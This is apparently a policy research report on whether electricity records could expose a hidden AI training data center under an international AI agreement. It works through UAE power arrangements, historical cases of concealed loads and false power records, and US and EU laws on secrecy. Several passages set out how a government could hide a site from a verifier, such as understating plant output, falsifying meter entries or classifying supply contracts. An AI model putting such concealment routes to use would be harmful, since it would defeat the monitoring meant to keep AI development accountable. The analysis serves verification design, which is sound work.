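A government could also choose a plant with no foreign owners. TAQA owns all of Al Dhafra, a 1,000 MW gas plant under construction in Abu Dhabi to supply data centers. Banks are lending about 85 percent of its 3.6 billion dirham ($980 million) cost. Khaleej Times (2025) lists British, German, South Korean and Chinese banks among them. If Al Dhafra ran at full power all year, TAQA and EWEC could hide the example site's electricity by understating the plant's output by 27 percent. The banks might not investigate as long as the plant stayed available and its loans were repaid.

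Two Chinese lenders, ICBC and Agricultural Bank of China, should receive some information about a power plant intended for data centers that will probably run American chips. If China were the verifier, it could compare the banks' figures with an official declaration, although the banks would know only about the plant.

### What do the links between Gulf countries record?

The Gulf Cooperation Council Interconnection Authority runs the power lines that connect the region's grids. It settles payments for planned and unplanned exchanges, so it needs accurate readings at the borders. But the Gulf states jointly own the authority, and Chambers describes cross-border trade as largely a matter for governments. Like border readings in Europe, the authority's records would not reveal a hidden site that ran on domestic power. A steady load would not cause unplanned flows across a border if the local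 control room knew about it and scheduled enough generation.

Gas imports are another possible source of outside records. The UAE imports some of its gas from Qatar through the Dolphin pipeline, which has carried roughly 2 billion cubic feet a day to the UAE. A gas plant that is 55 percent efficient would need about 39 million cubic feet a day to supply the example site, or about 2 percent of that flow. Qatar could contradict a false import figure but could not tell which power plant burned the gas.

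### Where does the UAE's AI campus stand?

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with a 1 GW data center called Stargate UAE. The data center is a project of the Emirati AI company G42 with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. In mid-November 2026, IT Business Net's newswire article *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026) still described the first 200 MW as "supposed to be live this year".

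The same article calculates that the campus's first phase would draw roughly 236 MW, with 196 MW going to about 100,000 Nvidia GB300 chips and the rest to cooling and other equipment. Running continuously, the first phase would use 2.1 terawatt-hours a year. *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (Hundt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) cites a Wood Mackenzie estimate that all the data centers in the UAE used about 3 terawatt-hours in 2025, out of national demand of 173.

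At full load, the 5 GW campus would use 51.7 terawatt-hours a year including cooling, or 30 percent of the 2025 national demand. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) gives a quarter, which matches the calculation without cooling. A load that large would be impossible to hide in national statistics, but it could hide a smaller one. The example site would add less than 5 percent to the campus's load, and a verifier with only approximate figures could mistake the increase for a change in cooling or in how heavily the declared chips were running.

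The plan may change because of the war with Iran. Sources told Reuters that the campus would probably become a network of data centers around the country, some of them underground (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Officials were also considering sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were under continuous review.

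Dispersing the campus would make it harder to check from above, but could also give another utility records of its power use. The UAE's main mountains are in the north and east, where Etihad Water and Electricity supplies power instead of EWEC. But both utilities are state-owned, so the extra records would help more against cheating by private actors than by the state.

### Who would meter the campus?

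Data centers in the Gulf generally can't buy electricity directly from an independent power plant, though data centers in the United States often do. Hundt and colleagues explain that Gulf data centers must use a state-backed buyer or generate their own power, which Abu Dhabi allows with a "self-supply" license. Large customers in Abu Dhabi usually sign long-term contracts with EWEC. Energy Connects' *TAQA and EWEC drive UAE’s AI strategy and net zero goals* reports that TAQA's transmission company will build grid connections for new sources of demand.

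EWEC would therefore probably hold the supply contract, and TAQA would probably read the main meter. G42 is tied to the same leadership as the two utilities. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls it, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. If the government wanted to understate the campus's electricity use, the supplier, the meter reader and the customer would all have reason to cooperate.

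According to MEES, Al Dhafra is due to start in 2027, as is a solar and battery project that will also supply AI data centers. If the first 200 MW opened before then, it would need power from existing plants or temporary generators.

The American partners could have better records. OpenAI and Oracle, which will operate the cluster, would need to know how many chips were working and how much power they drew, and could also know whether the chips were training a model. Microsoft should have similar information about the 200 MW of capacity it is adding through Khazna, G42's data center company. But these companies would know only about the buildings they used, so their records would not cover a hidden site with other chips and another operator.

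The US government may hold further records through its export licenses. In November 2025, it approved sales of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each to G42 and to Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, subject to security and reporting requirements. At the power draw given in the newswire article, 35,000 chips would need about 68 MW before cooling. US law generally keeps license details confidential, so it is unclear whether the companies have to report electricity use. Even if they report only chip deliveries and locations, a verifier could use those reports to estimate how much power each declared site should need.

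### How accurate were Khazna's statements about Ajman?

Satellite images provide a check that depends on neither the utilities nor the American partners. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists, an American policy research group, compared Khazna's announcements about a 100 MW data center in the emirate of Ajman with free images from May 2024 to November 2025. Some images came from Google Earth, and others came from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, whose images are much coarser, at ten meters per pixel.

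The first announcement was accurate. Khazna said on October 15, 2024, that construction had begun, and an image from the previous day showed disturbed ground and the outline of the site.

On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the building's "steel structures" were complete. But an image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations, and what appeared to be the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. According to the study, Khazna might have meant something else by "steel structures", but the statement is inaccurate if the term has its ordinary meaning.

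Khazna also changed the opening date, first promising that the site would operate by the third quarter of 2025, then saying in April that the initial phase would be complete in December 2026. The images made the later date look far more realistic.

These errors exaggerated Khazna's progress, whereas a company hiding a training site would want to understate it. The study still shows that outsiders can test a company's claims with few resources once they know where to look. According to the study, satellite images are better for following construction than for finding unknown sites or monitoring finished ones. It also notes that data centers in hot countries may put their substations indoors, which would remove one of the clearest signs of a large power connection.

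### Would these outsiders contradict their hosts?

The foreign shareholders and banks are independent enough to make false generation records risky. Their copies are outside the host state's control, and the UAE's investment treaties let many foreign investors take disputes to international arbitration. Lenders often have the right to step in if a plant company fails to meet its obligations, which gives them a reason to keep good records. A government can still remove foreign owners, as Russia did with Fortum and Uniper, though a Gulf state that did so would find it harder to finance its next plant.

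The foreign companies that hold these records would be less reliable as whistleblowers. Power contracts and loan agreements commonly contain confidentiality clauses, and a company that gave a foreign verifier its hourly data without permission could face a claim for damages. It might also lose future business. Mitsubishi has a 25-year contract in Qatar, and companies such as Kepco and Sumitomo compete for new projects across the region. They would have little to gain by reporting a suspicious pattern that did not cost them money.

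American technology companies depend on their hosts for land, power and permits. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that a host government may have the legal power to make companies disclose data or change their operations. The United States has some leverage over the UAE, which needs American chips. That leverage would help if the United States wanted to expose a breach. It would help much less if an American company had moved a prohibited training run to Abu Dhabi with the US government's approval, because the best-informed outsiders would then be among those breaking the rules.

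An AI agreement could make verification less dependent on voluntary disclosure. Confidentiality clauses usually exempt disclosures required by law, so Japan could pass a law ordering Mitsubishi and the Japanese lenders to give a verifier their records of Gulf plants. The host government could still object that its own law forbade the transfer. Gulf governments could avoid that conflict by consenting in advance and writing the verifier's access into new power contracts. Existing contracts would need amendments, and some will last for decades. The contract for Taweelah C, a planned 2,600 MW plant in Abu Dhabi with Saudi and Singaporean shareholders, runs until 2050, according to Zawya.

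## How have hidden loads and false power records come to light?

In every power system described so far, someone outside the data center could contradict at least part of a false record. Past cases give some evidence of how often such people speak up and how long they take to do so. Most of these cases involve fraud or cryptocurrency mining, and only one involves a national government hiding facilities from a foreign power.

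### Why did Enron's false schedules last so long?

Enron, an energy trading company, sent false schedules to California's system operator, CAISO, during the state's electricity crisis of 2000–01. Companies that scheduled power had to submit next-day schedules in which supply equaled their customers' demand. Enron often had more power than its customers needed, so it added fictitious customers to its schedules. It then delivered the extra power and collected the real-time price for it, a strategy traders called "fat boy".

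CAISO's *Analysis of Trading and Scheduling Strategies Described in Enron Memos* (2002) compares Enron's schedules with meter readings. During 2000, Enron routinely scheduled roughly double its customers' real load, an excess of 500 to 1,000 MW. The excess fell sharply around the start of December 2000, then returned from August to November 2001.

CAISO therefore had both the false figures and the readings that contradicted them, and it seems to have known about the discrepancy at the time. The federal regulator's staff report, *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (FERC, 2003), criticized CAISO for complacency and found that it ignored the false schedules when planning its daily operations. One generator, Reliant, told the regulator's staff that CAISO had created an artificial customer location so that Reliant could submit a balanced schedule.

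CAISO considered the practice harmless or even helpful because it partly offset false figures from California's three large private utilities, which habitually understated their demand in the day-ahead market to keep prices down. On August 26, 2000, northern California's largest utility, PG&E, expected to need 9,060 MW in the hour after noon but bought only 3,813 MW in advance. CAISO had to find the rest at short notice, and Enron's surplus made that easier. An independent record-holder may therefore tolerate false figures that help it do its job.

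CAISO and the state's power exchange reacted much faster to some other schemes. In May 1999, Enron scheduled 2,900 MW across a power line with 15 MW of available capacity. The power exchange investigated, and Enron paid a settlement. In the summer of 2000, Enron earned $54,000 in congestion payments by scheduling exports and then canceling them. CAISO banned the practice about five weeks after Enron first used it.

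Enron's later schemes were harder to detect because they involved several companies. In one called "Death Star", Enron scheduled power through California and back to its starting point over lines that CAISO did not control. No power flowed, but Enron collected payments for relieving congestion. Each record-holder saw only part of the loop. FERC found that the outside utilities' lines were crucial in helping Enron avoid detection. CAISO estimated that Enron might have earned about $2.8 million from circular schedules, but could not confirm which ones were false because forms that should have shown the power's source and destination were often missing or incomplete.

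Other traders had little reason to complain either. FERC found that many companies were willing to take part in a related scheme. In March 2001, an Enron employee warned colleagues to hide one route from Powerex, a Canadian competitor, because Powerex would try to use it too.

The schemes became public through memos by Enron's outside lawyers. The lawyers wrote them in December 2000, and one of them, Stephen Hall, warned Enron officials in person that month, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawyer says he warned Enron officials*. Enron went bankrupt a year later, and FERC opened its investigation in February 2002. At a U.S. Senate hearing that May, about 17 months after the memos were written, the committee's chairman said that Enron had provided them and FERC had just released them.

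CAISO's records became much more useful once investigators knew what to look for. FERC asked more than 130 companies to admit or deny, under oath, that they had used Enron's strategies. Sempra denied it, but CAISO's analysis later linked the company's schedules to several of those strategies. Investigators could not have tested the denial without a second set of records.

Enron's false schedules are an imperfect comparison for a hidden data center because they mostly invented demand rather than concealing it. CAISO's engineers also balanced the grid using measured load, so they knew how much power was flowing even when the schedules were false. FERC concluded that supply shortages and bad market design were the root causes of the crisis, though manipulation made it worse.

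### Why did false demand reductions leave no gap in the accounts?

Ketchup Caddy committed a smaller fraud that was even less visible on the grid. System operators pay some customers to be ready to cut their electricity use when supplies are short, and aggregators sign up these customers and collect the payments. Ketchup Caddy, which began as a business selling a ketchup holder for cars, became an aggregator in the market run by MISO, the system operator for much of the central United States. From 2019 to 2021, it registered customers who had never agreed to take part, and it had no way to make them use less electricity.

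The customers and their utilities had the information to contradict Ketchup Caddy, but the customers did not know they were registered, so they had no reason to complain. FERC's enforcement staff investigated, and FERC ordered the company and its owner to pay about $27 million, nearly all of it in penalties.

The company sold a promise, so no electricity went missing and the meters read correctly. An investigator has to ask the customer what is happening or visit the site, as with a mislabeled data center.

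### How did missing energy slow Europe's clocks?

From mid-January to early March 2018, Kosovo and Serbia took more electricity from the continental grid than scheduled, and the imbalance left a physical trace. Kosovo's grid operator had stopped covering the unpaid electricity use of the country's mainly Serb north, and Serbia's operator, which was formally responsible for balancing the area, did not make up the shortfall. The grid operators' association ENTSO-E put the missing energy at 113 GWh. That is an average of 94 MW over 50 days, enough to power about 72,000 H100 chips, not counting cooling.

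When demand exceeds supply, generators across the connected grid slow down slightly, and the frequency of the current falls below its normal 50 cycles per second (50 Hz). Many oven and radio clocks keep time by counting these cycles, so they fall behind. The error is

clock error = (average frequency − 50) / 50 × elapsed time

The average frequency during this period was about 49.996 Hz. Over 50 days, or 4.32 million seconds, the formula gives a clock error of −346 seconds. This matches ENTSO-E's report that clocks were nearly six minutes slow.

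Grid operators used border meters to work out who was responsible. They could not tell from the slow clocks, because the frequency is the same across the whole continental grid. Neither Serbia nor Kosovo could change its neighbors' readings, so this is a good example of independent record-holders establishing the truth. ENTSO-E named the area publicly about seven weeks after the problem began, though its members probably knew sooner. The operators had an easier task than a verifier would, since Serbia and Kosovo openly blamed each other and neither tried very hard to hide the shortfall.

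Physics exposes only a load that nobody has arranged to supply. A government hiding a data center would simply schedule enough generation for it.

### How did a Chinese city disguise a cryptocurrency mine?

Xiao Yi, the Communist Party chief of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, helped a cryptocurrency mining company pass itself off as a big data and cloud computing business. Shen (2023), in *Expelled Communist Party official named and shamed in televised confession*, reports the state broadcaster's account of the case. Xiao asked government departments to fabricate statistics and reclassify the company's electricity use. When other officials came to inspect the site, the company staged a false display for them.

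The company ran 160,000 mining machines and used 10 percent of the city's electricity from 2017 to 2020. Its foreign partner, Genesis Mining, later sued for the return of 560,000 graphics processors and 60,580 specialized bitcoin machines, according to The Block's *The story behind a massive bitcoin mining heist in China* (2021). If each processor drew about 150 watts and each bitcoin machine about 1.35 kilowatts, this equipment would have drawn roughly 166 MW at full load, more than a cluster of 100,000 H100s would draw.

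Several parties could have contradicted the cloud computing story. The local grid company presumably knew how much electricity the site used, though it may have accepted the explanation. Many of the more than 1,000 people who worked there must have known what the machines did. Genesis Mining certainly knew, because it owned much of the equipment and received income from it. There is no sign that any of them challenged the story while the business was going well.

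The partners fell out in September 2018, when the site's operator stopped paying Genesis its share of the income. Genesis sued the following year. The Block's sources said the case was difficult at first because the local government protected the defendant, so Genesis also asked the German embassy for help. China's Supreme Court eventually ordered the return of nearly half a million processors. TechNode's *Corrupt Chinese official case offers clues on the country's crypto mining ban* (2021) dates the Chinese courts' ruling for Genesis to June 2021. The Party expelled Xiao that November.

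The Block suggests that the lawsuit drew senior officials' attention to the mine and to the local government's part in hiding it. This seems likely, but the Party's announcement gave few details, and Beijing was already cracking down on cryptocurrency mining. The later account of the false statistics comes from a televised confession, and the government chose what to broadcast.

*Crypto-mining Chinese official given life in prison* (Shen, 2023) reports that the court dated Xiao's support for mining companies from 2017 to 2021. The deception therefore lasted about four years, even though the mining used a tenth of a city's electricity. The cloud computing label gave anyone who noticed the load an innocent explanation for it. Genesis went to court over its machines and income, and might never have done so if it had kept receiving its money.

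### How did Yunnan and Jiangsu find other miners?

By the end of September 2021, Yunnan's energy authority had identified 246 small and midsize hydropower stations supplying Bitcoin miners and told them to stop, according to Forkast's *China's Yunnan province eradicates illegal power supply for Bitcoin mining*. Ending this supply would save up to about 2 terawatt-hours a year, about 85 percent of what the 270 MW example site would use. The average station supplied less than 1 MW, enough for about 700 H100s.

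The supply was illegal, but it is unclear whether the stations also falsified their accounts. Each station's owner knew how much power it had sold and to whom. If the power went straight to the miners, the grid company might have noticed only that a station delivered less power than the river's flow would suggest. Forkast does not report how long the sales had gone on or how officials identified each station. The announcement came during a national campaign against mining, so the authorities had a strong reason to look for such sales.

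Officials in Jiangsu looked for illegal cryptocurrency miners through their internet connections rather than their electricity use. Miners usually connect their machines to shared online services called pools, and those connections can reveal where the machines are. *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China's state firms* (2021), a Bloomberg report published by Fortune, describes how investigators could trace the locations to electricity accounts. Jiangsu found about 4,500 internet addresses linked to illegal mining, around a fifth of them at public institutions.

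The miners used 260,000 kWh a day, an average of about 11 MW. If that figure covers all 4,500 addresses, each drew an average of 2.4 kW, about as much as a kettle. The province used 637.4 terawatt-hours in 2020, according to China Daily's *China's Jiangsu sees record power consumption in 2020* (2021), so the mining made up about 0.015 percent of its demand. Engineers could not have seen this in provincial totals, and a few extra machines would barely have changed the meter reading even at a single university.

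Network records worked well here because the miners had to contact outside services. A single AI data center could train a model without contacting any. A training run split among 20 sites would need fast connections between them, which a telecom company might notice, but a government could provide private lines.

### What did the CIA learn from a magazine photograph?

The Soviet Union kept the electricity supply of its atomic plants secret. The CIA wanted to know how much electricity they used because it could then estimate how much nuclear material they made. In July 1958, the magazine *Ogonëk* published a photograph of the control room for the power grid in the Urals, an industrial region with several atomic sites. A diagram on the wall showed power plants, substations and the lines between them, but censors had covered the names and meters. Henry Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture*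 explains how his CIA colleague Charles Reeves, who had once run a similar control room in Boston, worked out what the diagram showed.

Reeves first recognized a hydroelectric station near Perm on the diagram by the arrangement of its power lines, which he had seen in a Soviet trade journal. Other Soviet publications mentioned two 220-kilovolt lines from this station to a substation serving the city of Sverdlovsk, where they met another line from the east. Reeves followed these lines on the diagram to identify the substation and several other points.

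Reeves then needed to know what the symbols meant. If certain dots stood for generators, two power plants that he had tentatively identified should have eight and five dots. The photograph seemed to show those numbers, which matched what British visitors had reported in 1957. He could now use the number of dots to identify other plants.

Three large substations on the diagram did not appear to serve cities. Reeves matched them to known or suspected atomic sites, including a uranium enrichment plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk. But the diagram showed only one line reaching the Sverdlovsk substation from the north, although the Soviet press had reported two lines "to Sverdlovsk" from a northern power plant at Nizhnyaya Tura.

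Reeves solved the problem with a Soviet book celebrating 40 years of electricity in the Urals, which gave the length of the first line as 102 miles. He measured that distance along the railroad from Nizhnyaya Tura and reached Verkh-Neyvinsk, not Sverdlovsk. Both lines went to the enrichment plant, and only one continued to the city. A photograph from a spy balloon later showed that the lines bypassed the large industrial city of Nizhniy Tagil, so the northern power plant existed only to supply atomic sites.

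Reeves concluded that seven 110-kilovolt lines and three 220-kilovolt lines supplied Verkh-Neyvinsk. He used the layout of the network and the output of the connected power plants to estimate, in April 1959, that the site used 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15 percent. He put the plutonium reactor at Kyshtym at 150 MW, plus or minus 30 percent. That July, an American U-2 spy plane photographed Verkh-Neyvinsk, and the images showed that Reeves's estimate for the site was about 10 percent too high, so the true figure was about 910 MW.

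This took eight months of work and some luck. Reeves recalled using 103 references from Soviet newspapers and journals, 4 reports by visiting delegations, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. He also found another copy of the magazine picture that showed slightly more of the diagram, which let him infer a substation at Verkh-Neyvinsk. By then, Soviet atomic plants in the Urals had been operating for about a decade.

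None of the Soviet journalists and engineers who published these details meant to expose anything. Censors checked each publication, but keeping the secret also required them to foresee what a reader could learn by combining several. Russia's ban on publishing electricity data in December 2026 would remove many of the modern equivalents of these publications.

The method would be much less effective against an AI data center. An error of 15 percent on 1,000 MW is 150 MW, more than the 130 MW that 100,000 H100s would draw. A cluster that size could have run at the enrichment plant without contradicting the estimate. It also helped that the CIA already had a good idea of where the Urals sites were.

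The CIA found a secret atomic site near Tomsk, in Siberia, without using electricity data. Lowenhaupt, in *Mission to Birch Woods*, recalls that a German prisoner of war who had worked nearby as a tailor reported 12,000 prisoners going to work in a fenced area. A fur hat from someone who had recently lived in Tomsk carried traces of slightly enriched uranium. Lowenhaupt picked the tailor's spot as the target for a U-2 flight in August 1957, and the photographs confirmed the location.

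Two years after Reeves's success, photo analysts tried working in the other direction, from a large power supply to the industry that used it. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* (1961) estimates the region's generating capacity at 6,500 MW. The analysts searched the area south of Sverdlovsk for new industries that could explain so much power but found none where the sky was clear. They also saw two probable 110-kilovolt lines disappear under clouds near the town of Arti, where they knew of no industry that needed them. The unexplained power gave them a reason to look again, but they could not identify its user from the power supply alone.

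### Who exposed the falsehoods?

The table compares the seven cases. The estimates of size and duration are rough.

| Case | What was false or hidden | Size | Duration | Who could contradict it | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Demand that did not exist | 500 to 1,000 MW | Most of 2000 and part of 2001 | CAISO | Lawyers' memos, after bankruptcy |
| Ketchup Caddy | Promised cuts in demand | About $27 million in penalties and repayments | About two years | Customers and their utilities | Federal investigators |
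| Kosovo and Serbia | Schedules that claimed supply and demand would match | 94 MW on average | About seven weeks | Neighboring grid operators | Grid frequency and border meters |
| Fuzhou | Purpose of the load, official statistics | A tenth of the city's electricity | About four years | Foreign partner, staff, possibly the grid company | Probably the partner's lawsuit, then Party investigators |
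| Yunnan | Illegal supply to miners | Up to 228 MW on average | Unknown | Owners of the power stations | Provincial crackdown |
| Jiangsu | Mining on other customers' accounts | 11 MW on average | Unknown | Internet companies | Network addresses |
| Urals | Power supply of atomic plants | About 910 MW at Verkh-Neyvinsk | About a decade | Soviet engineers and officials | Foreign intelligence |

Independent electricity companies exposed the problem in only one case, Kosovo and Serbia, and the holders of the most useful records there were in other countries. CAISO's records contradicted Enron's schedules, but the public learned about the schemes from the memos. Such companies also did not expose two cases from earlier sections. Environmental groups counted xAI's turbines in Memphis, and Russia's state-controlled grid companies found illegal mines by searching their own records for losses.

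These cases suggest that independent records are often better for confirming a suspicion than for raising one. CAISO could test Sempra's denial after the memos had described what to look for, and European operators could trace an imbalance to its source after everyone's clocks had revealed it. A verifier would therefore benefit from the right to request records quickly when a satellite image or an informant pointed to a site.

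People with money at stake did not reliably speak up either. In the survival model, a competitor that was losing money had a 0.6 chance of exposing a falsification. That may be too high for electricity traders who could profit by copying the trick. Genesis Mining did fight back, but it had lost control of hundreds of thousands of machines. A retailer whose costs rose by 0.9 percent would have much less reason to spend years in court.

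Most of the exposures would also have come too late to stop a 90-day training run. Of the cases whose length is known, only the Kosovo and Serbia imbalance ended within 90 days. Late exposure could still deter a government that feared sanctions, but the developer would already have the trained model.

### How many concealments never come to light?

Hagen's objection to Grimes's leak rates applies to these cases too, because a load that someone hid successfully would not appear in the table.

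This bias makes it hard to compare power systems by counting scandals. If ten false records came to light in a liberalized market and two under state utilities, there could have been 20 attempts in each system, with half exposed in the market and a tenth under the state utilities. But there could also have been 100 attempts in the market, with a tenth exposed, and four under the state utilities, with half exposed. The number of known cases would be the same, even though the market was better at exposing false records in the first scenario and worse in the second.

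Governments also influence which cases become public. American regulators publish their orders and hold hearings, so frauds like Enron's leave thousands of pages of evidence. China broadcast Xiao's confession during a campaign against mining, when his punishment served as a warning to other officials. Neither government would likely publicize a secret site of its own. The lack of a known recent case of a government hiding a large computing site in its electricity records is therefore weak evidence that none has.

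The durations in the table are also biased, because they include only concealments that ended. One that has lasted 20 years and continues would not appear. Archives opened when a government falls or declassifies its files can correct some of this bias, because they may describe secrets that nobody discovered at the time. That would help historians more than a verifier who needs an answer within months.

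Random inspections would give a verifier better evidence. If inspectors chose 59 large electricity customers at random and found no false labels, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 5 percent of all large customers had one. In a country with 1,000 large customers, up to about 50 sites could still be hidden, so the verifier would have to inspect many more customers or concentrate on the most suspicious. The list of customers would also have to be complete, since inspectors cannot select a site that is missing from it.

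A government that wanted to comply could also test its own power companies. A few officials could connect a 6 MW load under a false label, tell nobody else, and measure how long the companies took to notice. Repeated tests would give an estimate of how often the records expose private cheating. They would be much less informative about state cheating, because the companies' employees might behave differently if the government had told them to ignore it.

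## Can a government order every record-holder to keep the same secret?

The main objection to relying on independent companies in a liberalized market to expose state cheating is that they all have to obey the same government. It could classify a data center and forbid the grid company, the retailer and the system operator to reveal anything about it. If they all obeyed, eight record-holders would protect the record little better than one, as in the survival model with a common order.

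How well such an order would work depends on what the government demanded. It could demand silence, in which case employees would keep accurate records of the 270 MW example site but not discuss them with outsiders. It could withhold information from publication, for example by leaving the site out of a public list of large loads. Or it could demand a false entry, such as a meter reading of 135 MW or a fictitious customer.

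An inspector who later gained access to the records could still find the site if the government had only silenced the companies or withheld a publication. A false entry would mislead the inspector, but it would have to match the other companies' records.

### Which American laws could keep the site secret?

The US president sets most of the rules for classifying information. Under Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2010), officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it, or had someone else produce it. An earlier order by President Bush used the same test. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Classified National Security Information* (2010) still cited Obama's order as its authority in July 2026.

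A power company's meter readings do not obviously meet this test, because the company produces them to bill its customer. The government could put a secrecy clause in the supply contract instead. It could also give a few employees security clearances and tell them the site's purpose only after they signed a nondisclosure agreement. Those employees could go to prison for revealing that purpose. Their colleagues would know only that an unnamed customer used a lot of power.

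The order also prohibits officials from classifying information to conceal a violation of law. A ratified treaty is part of federal law, so officials could not lawfully classify a training site just to hide a breach of an AI agreement. But they could give another reason, such as protecting military research, and the president could amend the order.

Gag orders would probably add little. The FBI can use national security letters to demand customer records from telephone and internet companies, banks and credit bureaus, and it can forbid the recipient to mention the demand. The laws authorizing these letters do not list electric utilities. The gag orders also conceal an investigation rather than a customer, which is what the government would want to hide here.

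Other rules let federal agencies withhold records. *18 CFR § 388.113* (2020) protects engineering details of the grid that could help someone plan an attack, but not information that simply gives a facility's general location. FERC could use it to withhold a diagram of the site's substation, but not the fact that the substation exists. The U.S. Code's *Operational files of the National Security Agency* allows the NSA's director to exempt some of the agency's files from public disclosure, though the exemption does not cover the files of the agency's electricity supplier.

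### Does any American law allow a false entry?

An exception in securities law is the nearest thing to a legal basis for false company records. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* requires companies listed on a stock exchange to keep books that accurately reflect their transactions. A company is exempt from this duty if it is acting on a specific written directive that the head of a national security agency issued with the president's authority. Each directive expires after a year unless the agency renews it, and the agency must send an annual summary to Congress's intelligence committees.

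It is unclear whether the exception allows a company to write down something false or only to leave something out. *Proposed Amendatory Language (S. 305)* (1977), an early draft, suggests that its drafters were thinking of false or misleading entries. They worried that book entries "designed to protect such information" might otherwise break the law. But the enacted exception covers only the duty to keep accurate books. It does not mention a separate paragraph, added in 1988, that forbids anyone to knowingly falsify those books, so a cautious company lawyer would want clearer assurance that false entries are allowed.

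The exception also permits cooperation but does not require it, so a utility could refuse. It does not cover a city utility or a cooperative that has no duty to keep books under securities law. It changes only securities law, so a utility would still have to follow the market rules that require accurate meter data.

In May 2006, President Bush let the director of national intelligence authorize these directives, in a memorandum published in the Federal Register as *Assignment of Function Relating to Granting of Authority* (2006). William McLucas, a former enforcement chief at the securities regulator, warned that companies might have books and records that nobody knew about (Infowarrior's *Intelligence Czar Can Waive SEC Rules*, a repost of a BusinessWeek story). The annual summaries are not public, so outsiders can't tell how often agencies have issued directives or whether any power company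 has received one.

Federal agencies have much clearer permission to misstate their own published accounts. In October 2018, the board that sets their accounting standards issued one for classified activities (FASAB, *Classified Activities*). FAS's *Accounting Board Okays Deceptive Budget Practices* (2018) explains that an agency can now publicly report spending under the wrong heading if it keeps accurate accounts for auditors with security clearances. The board has also prepared a classified interpretation, so the public cannot read all of the rules.

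An agency that ran the example site could therefore hide its $118 million electricity bill under another heading, but the utility would still record a sale of 2,365 GWh.

### How far does the EU's national security exemption go?

Under Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, no member state has to supply information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests. Under the Treaty on European Union, national security remains each member state's sole responsibility. A government could cite these provisions to keep the example site out of its reports to the European Commission. If the site served only defense, it would be exempt from reporting to the EU's data center database.

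The exemption has limits. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that a government must show why it needs to rely on Article 346. In 2020, the court held that EU law still applies when a government makes telecom companies hand over data for national security. By analogy, an order to a power company might have to comply with EU law, but the court has not considered such a case.

Neither treaty empowers a government to make a company falsify a record. National laws matter more here, and some let intelligence services use false identities. German law, for example, allows the domestic intelligence service to use cover documents. A front company might sign a supply contract with such documents, but the documents would not oblige the grid operator to change a meter reading.

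The table summarizes the powers on both sides of the Atlantic.

| Demand | United States | EU member states | Could it bind a private power company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Classification, nondisclosure agreements, contract clauses | National secrecy laws, contract clauses | Yes |
| Withholding a publication | Protection of grid details, exemption for NSA files | Article 346, exemption of defense sites from the database | Mostly unnecessary, because agencies do the publishing |
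| False entry | Agencies can misstate their own accounts; unclear exception for listed companies | Cover documents for intelligence services in some countries | No express power to compel it |

A government might ignore these limits in an emergency, or a company might falsify a record as a favor. But officials who asked employees for a false entry would expose them to a legal risk that they would not face by staying silent.

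### What did the power company know about Oak Ridge?

American facilities offer a partial test of these powers in practice. During the Second World War, the government secretly built a complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to enrich uranium for the first atomic bombs. The federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) supplied it with electricity for about three years, and not even TVA's chairman knew what the power was for, according to TVA's *Powering World War II*.

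Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer who headed the district that ran Oak Ridge, later wrote that the complex used one-seventh of the electricity generated in the United States. The National Park Service's *Oak Ridge Wayside* still quotes this figure, but it is far too high. Reed's *Kilowatts to Kilotons* compares the complex's consumption with national statistics. In August 1945, its peak month, Oak Ridge used about 200 million kWh, an average of 269 MW. The country generated about 22,700 million kWh in a typical month, so Oak Ridge's share was about 0.9 percent.

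Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of TVA's capacity. Oak Ridge's lines could deliver up to 310 MW, about an eighth of the 2,507 MW TVA could generate by then. The complex also had its own power plant, which the Department of Energy (2013) rates at 238 MW, so TVA's meters alone may not have shown the full load.

Oak Ridge's peak load happened to be almost exactly the example site's 270 MW. TVA could accurately meter the power it supplied without endangering the secret. It already supplied the world's largest aluminum plant, and about three-quarters of the valley's electricity went to war industries, so another big wartime customer needed little explanation. A TVA engineer who talked could have revealed that there was a large load and where it was, but probably not that it was for building a bomb.

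Oak Ridge is weak evidence about liberalized markets, because one federal utility supplied it in wartime. The enrichment plants of the 1950s are a better comparison.

### Why did the next plants buy their power openly?

In 1952, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) announced a roughly $2 billion expansion of uranium enrichment. That August, it named Pike County, Ohio, as the site of a new plant, according to the PORTS Virtual Museum. Private utilities formed the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation on October 1 to supply the plant with electricity, and two weeks later it signed a 25-year contract with the AEC (OVEC).

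The contract scheduled the plant's demand to rise from less than 1 MW in October 1952 to 1,800 MW in November 1956. The 1956 figure is nearly seven times Oak Ridge's wartime peak and enough for about 1.4 million H100 chips, not counting cooling. The new company built two coal plants with a combined capacity of 2,390 MW. By 1957, the AEC was using 6.7 percent of the country's electricity, according to a passage quoted in *Making of the Atomic Bomb; Dark Sun*, a reader's notes on Richard Rhodes's histories.

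Secrecy would have been much harder to arrange than at Oak Ridge. Ten utility groups put up the capital, 15 power companies agreed to provide backup power and take any surplus, and banks and other investors lent most of the money. All of them needed to know how much electricity the plant would buy and for how long.

The government instead protected the enrichment technology and the amount of uranium. The contract still revealed valuable information. Charles Reeves of the CIA spent eight months working out the power supply of a Soviet enrichment plant, but a Soviet analyst could have learned the same about an American plant from public announcements.

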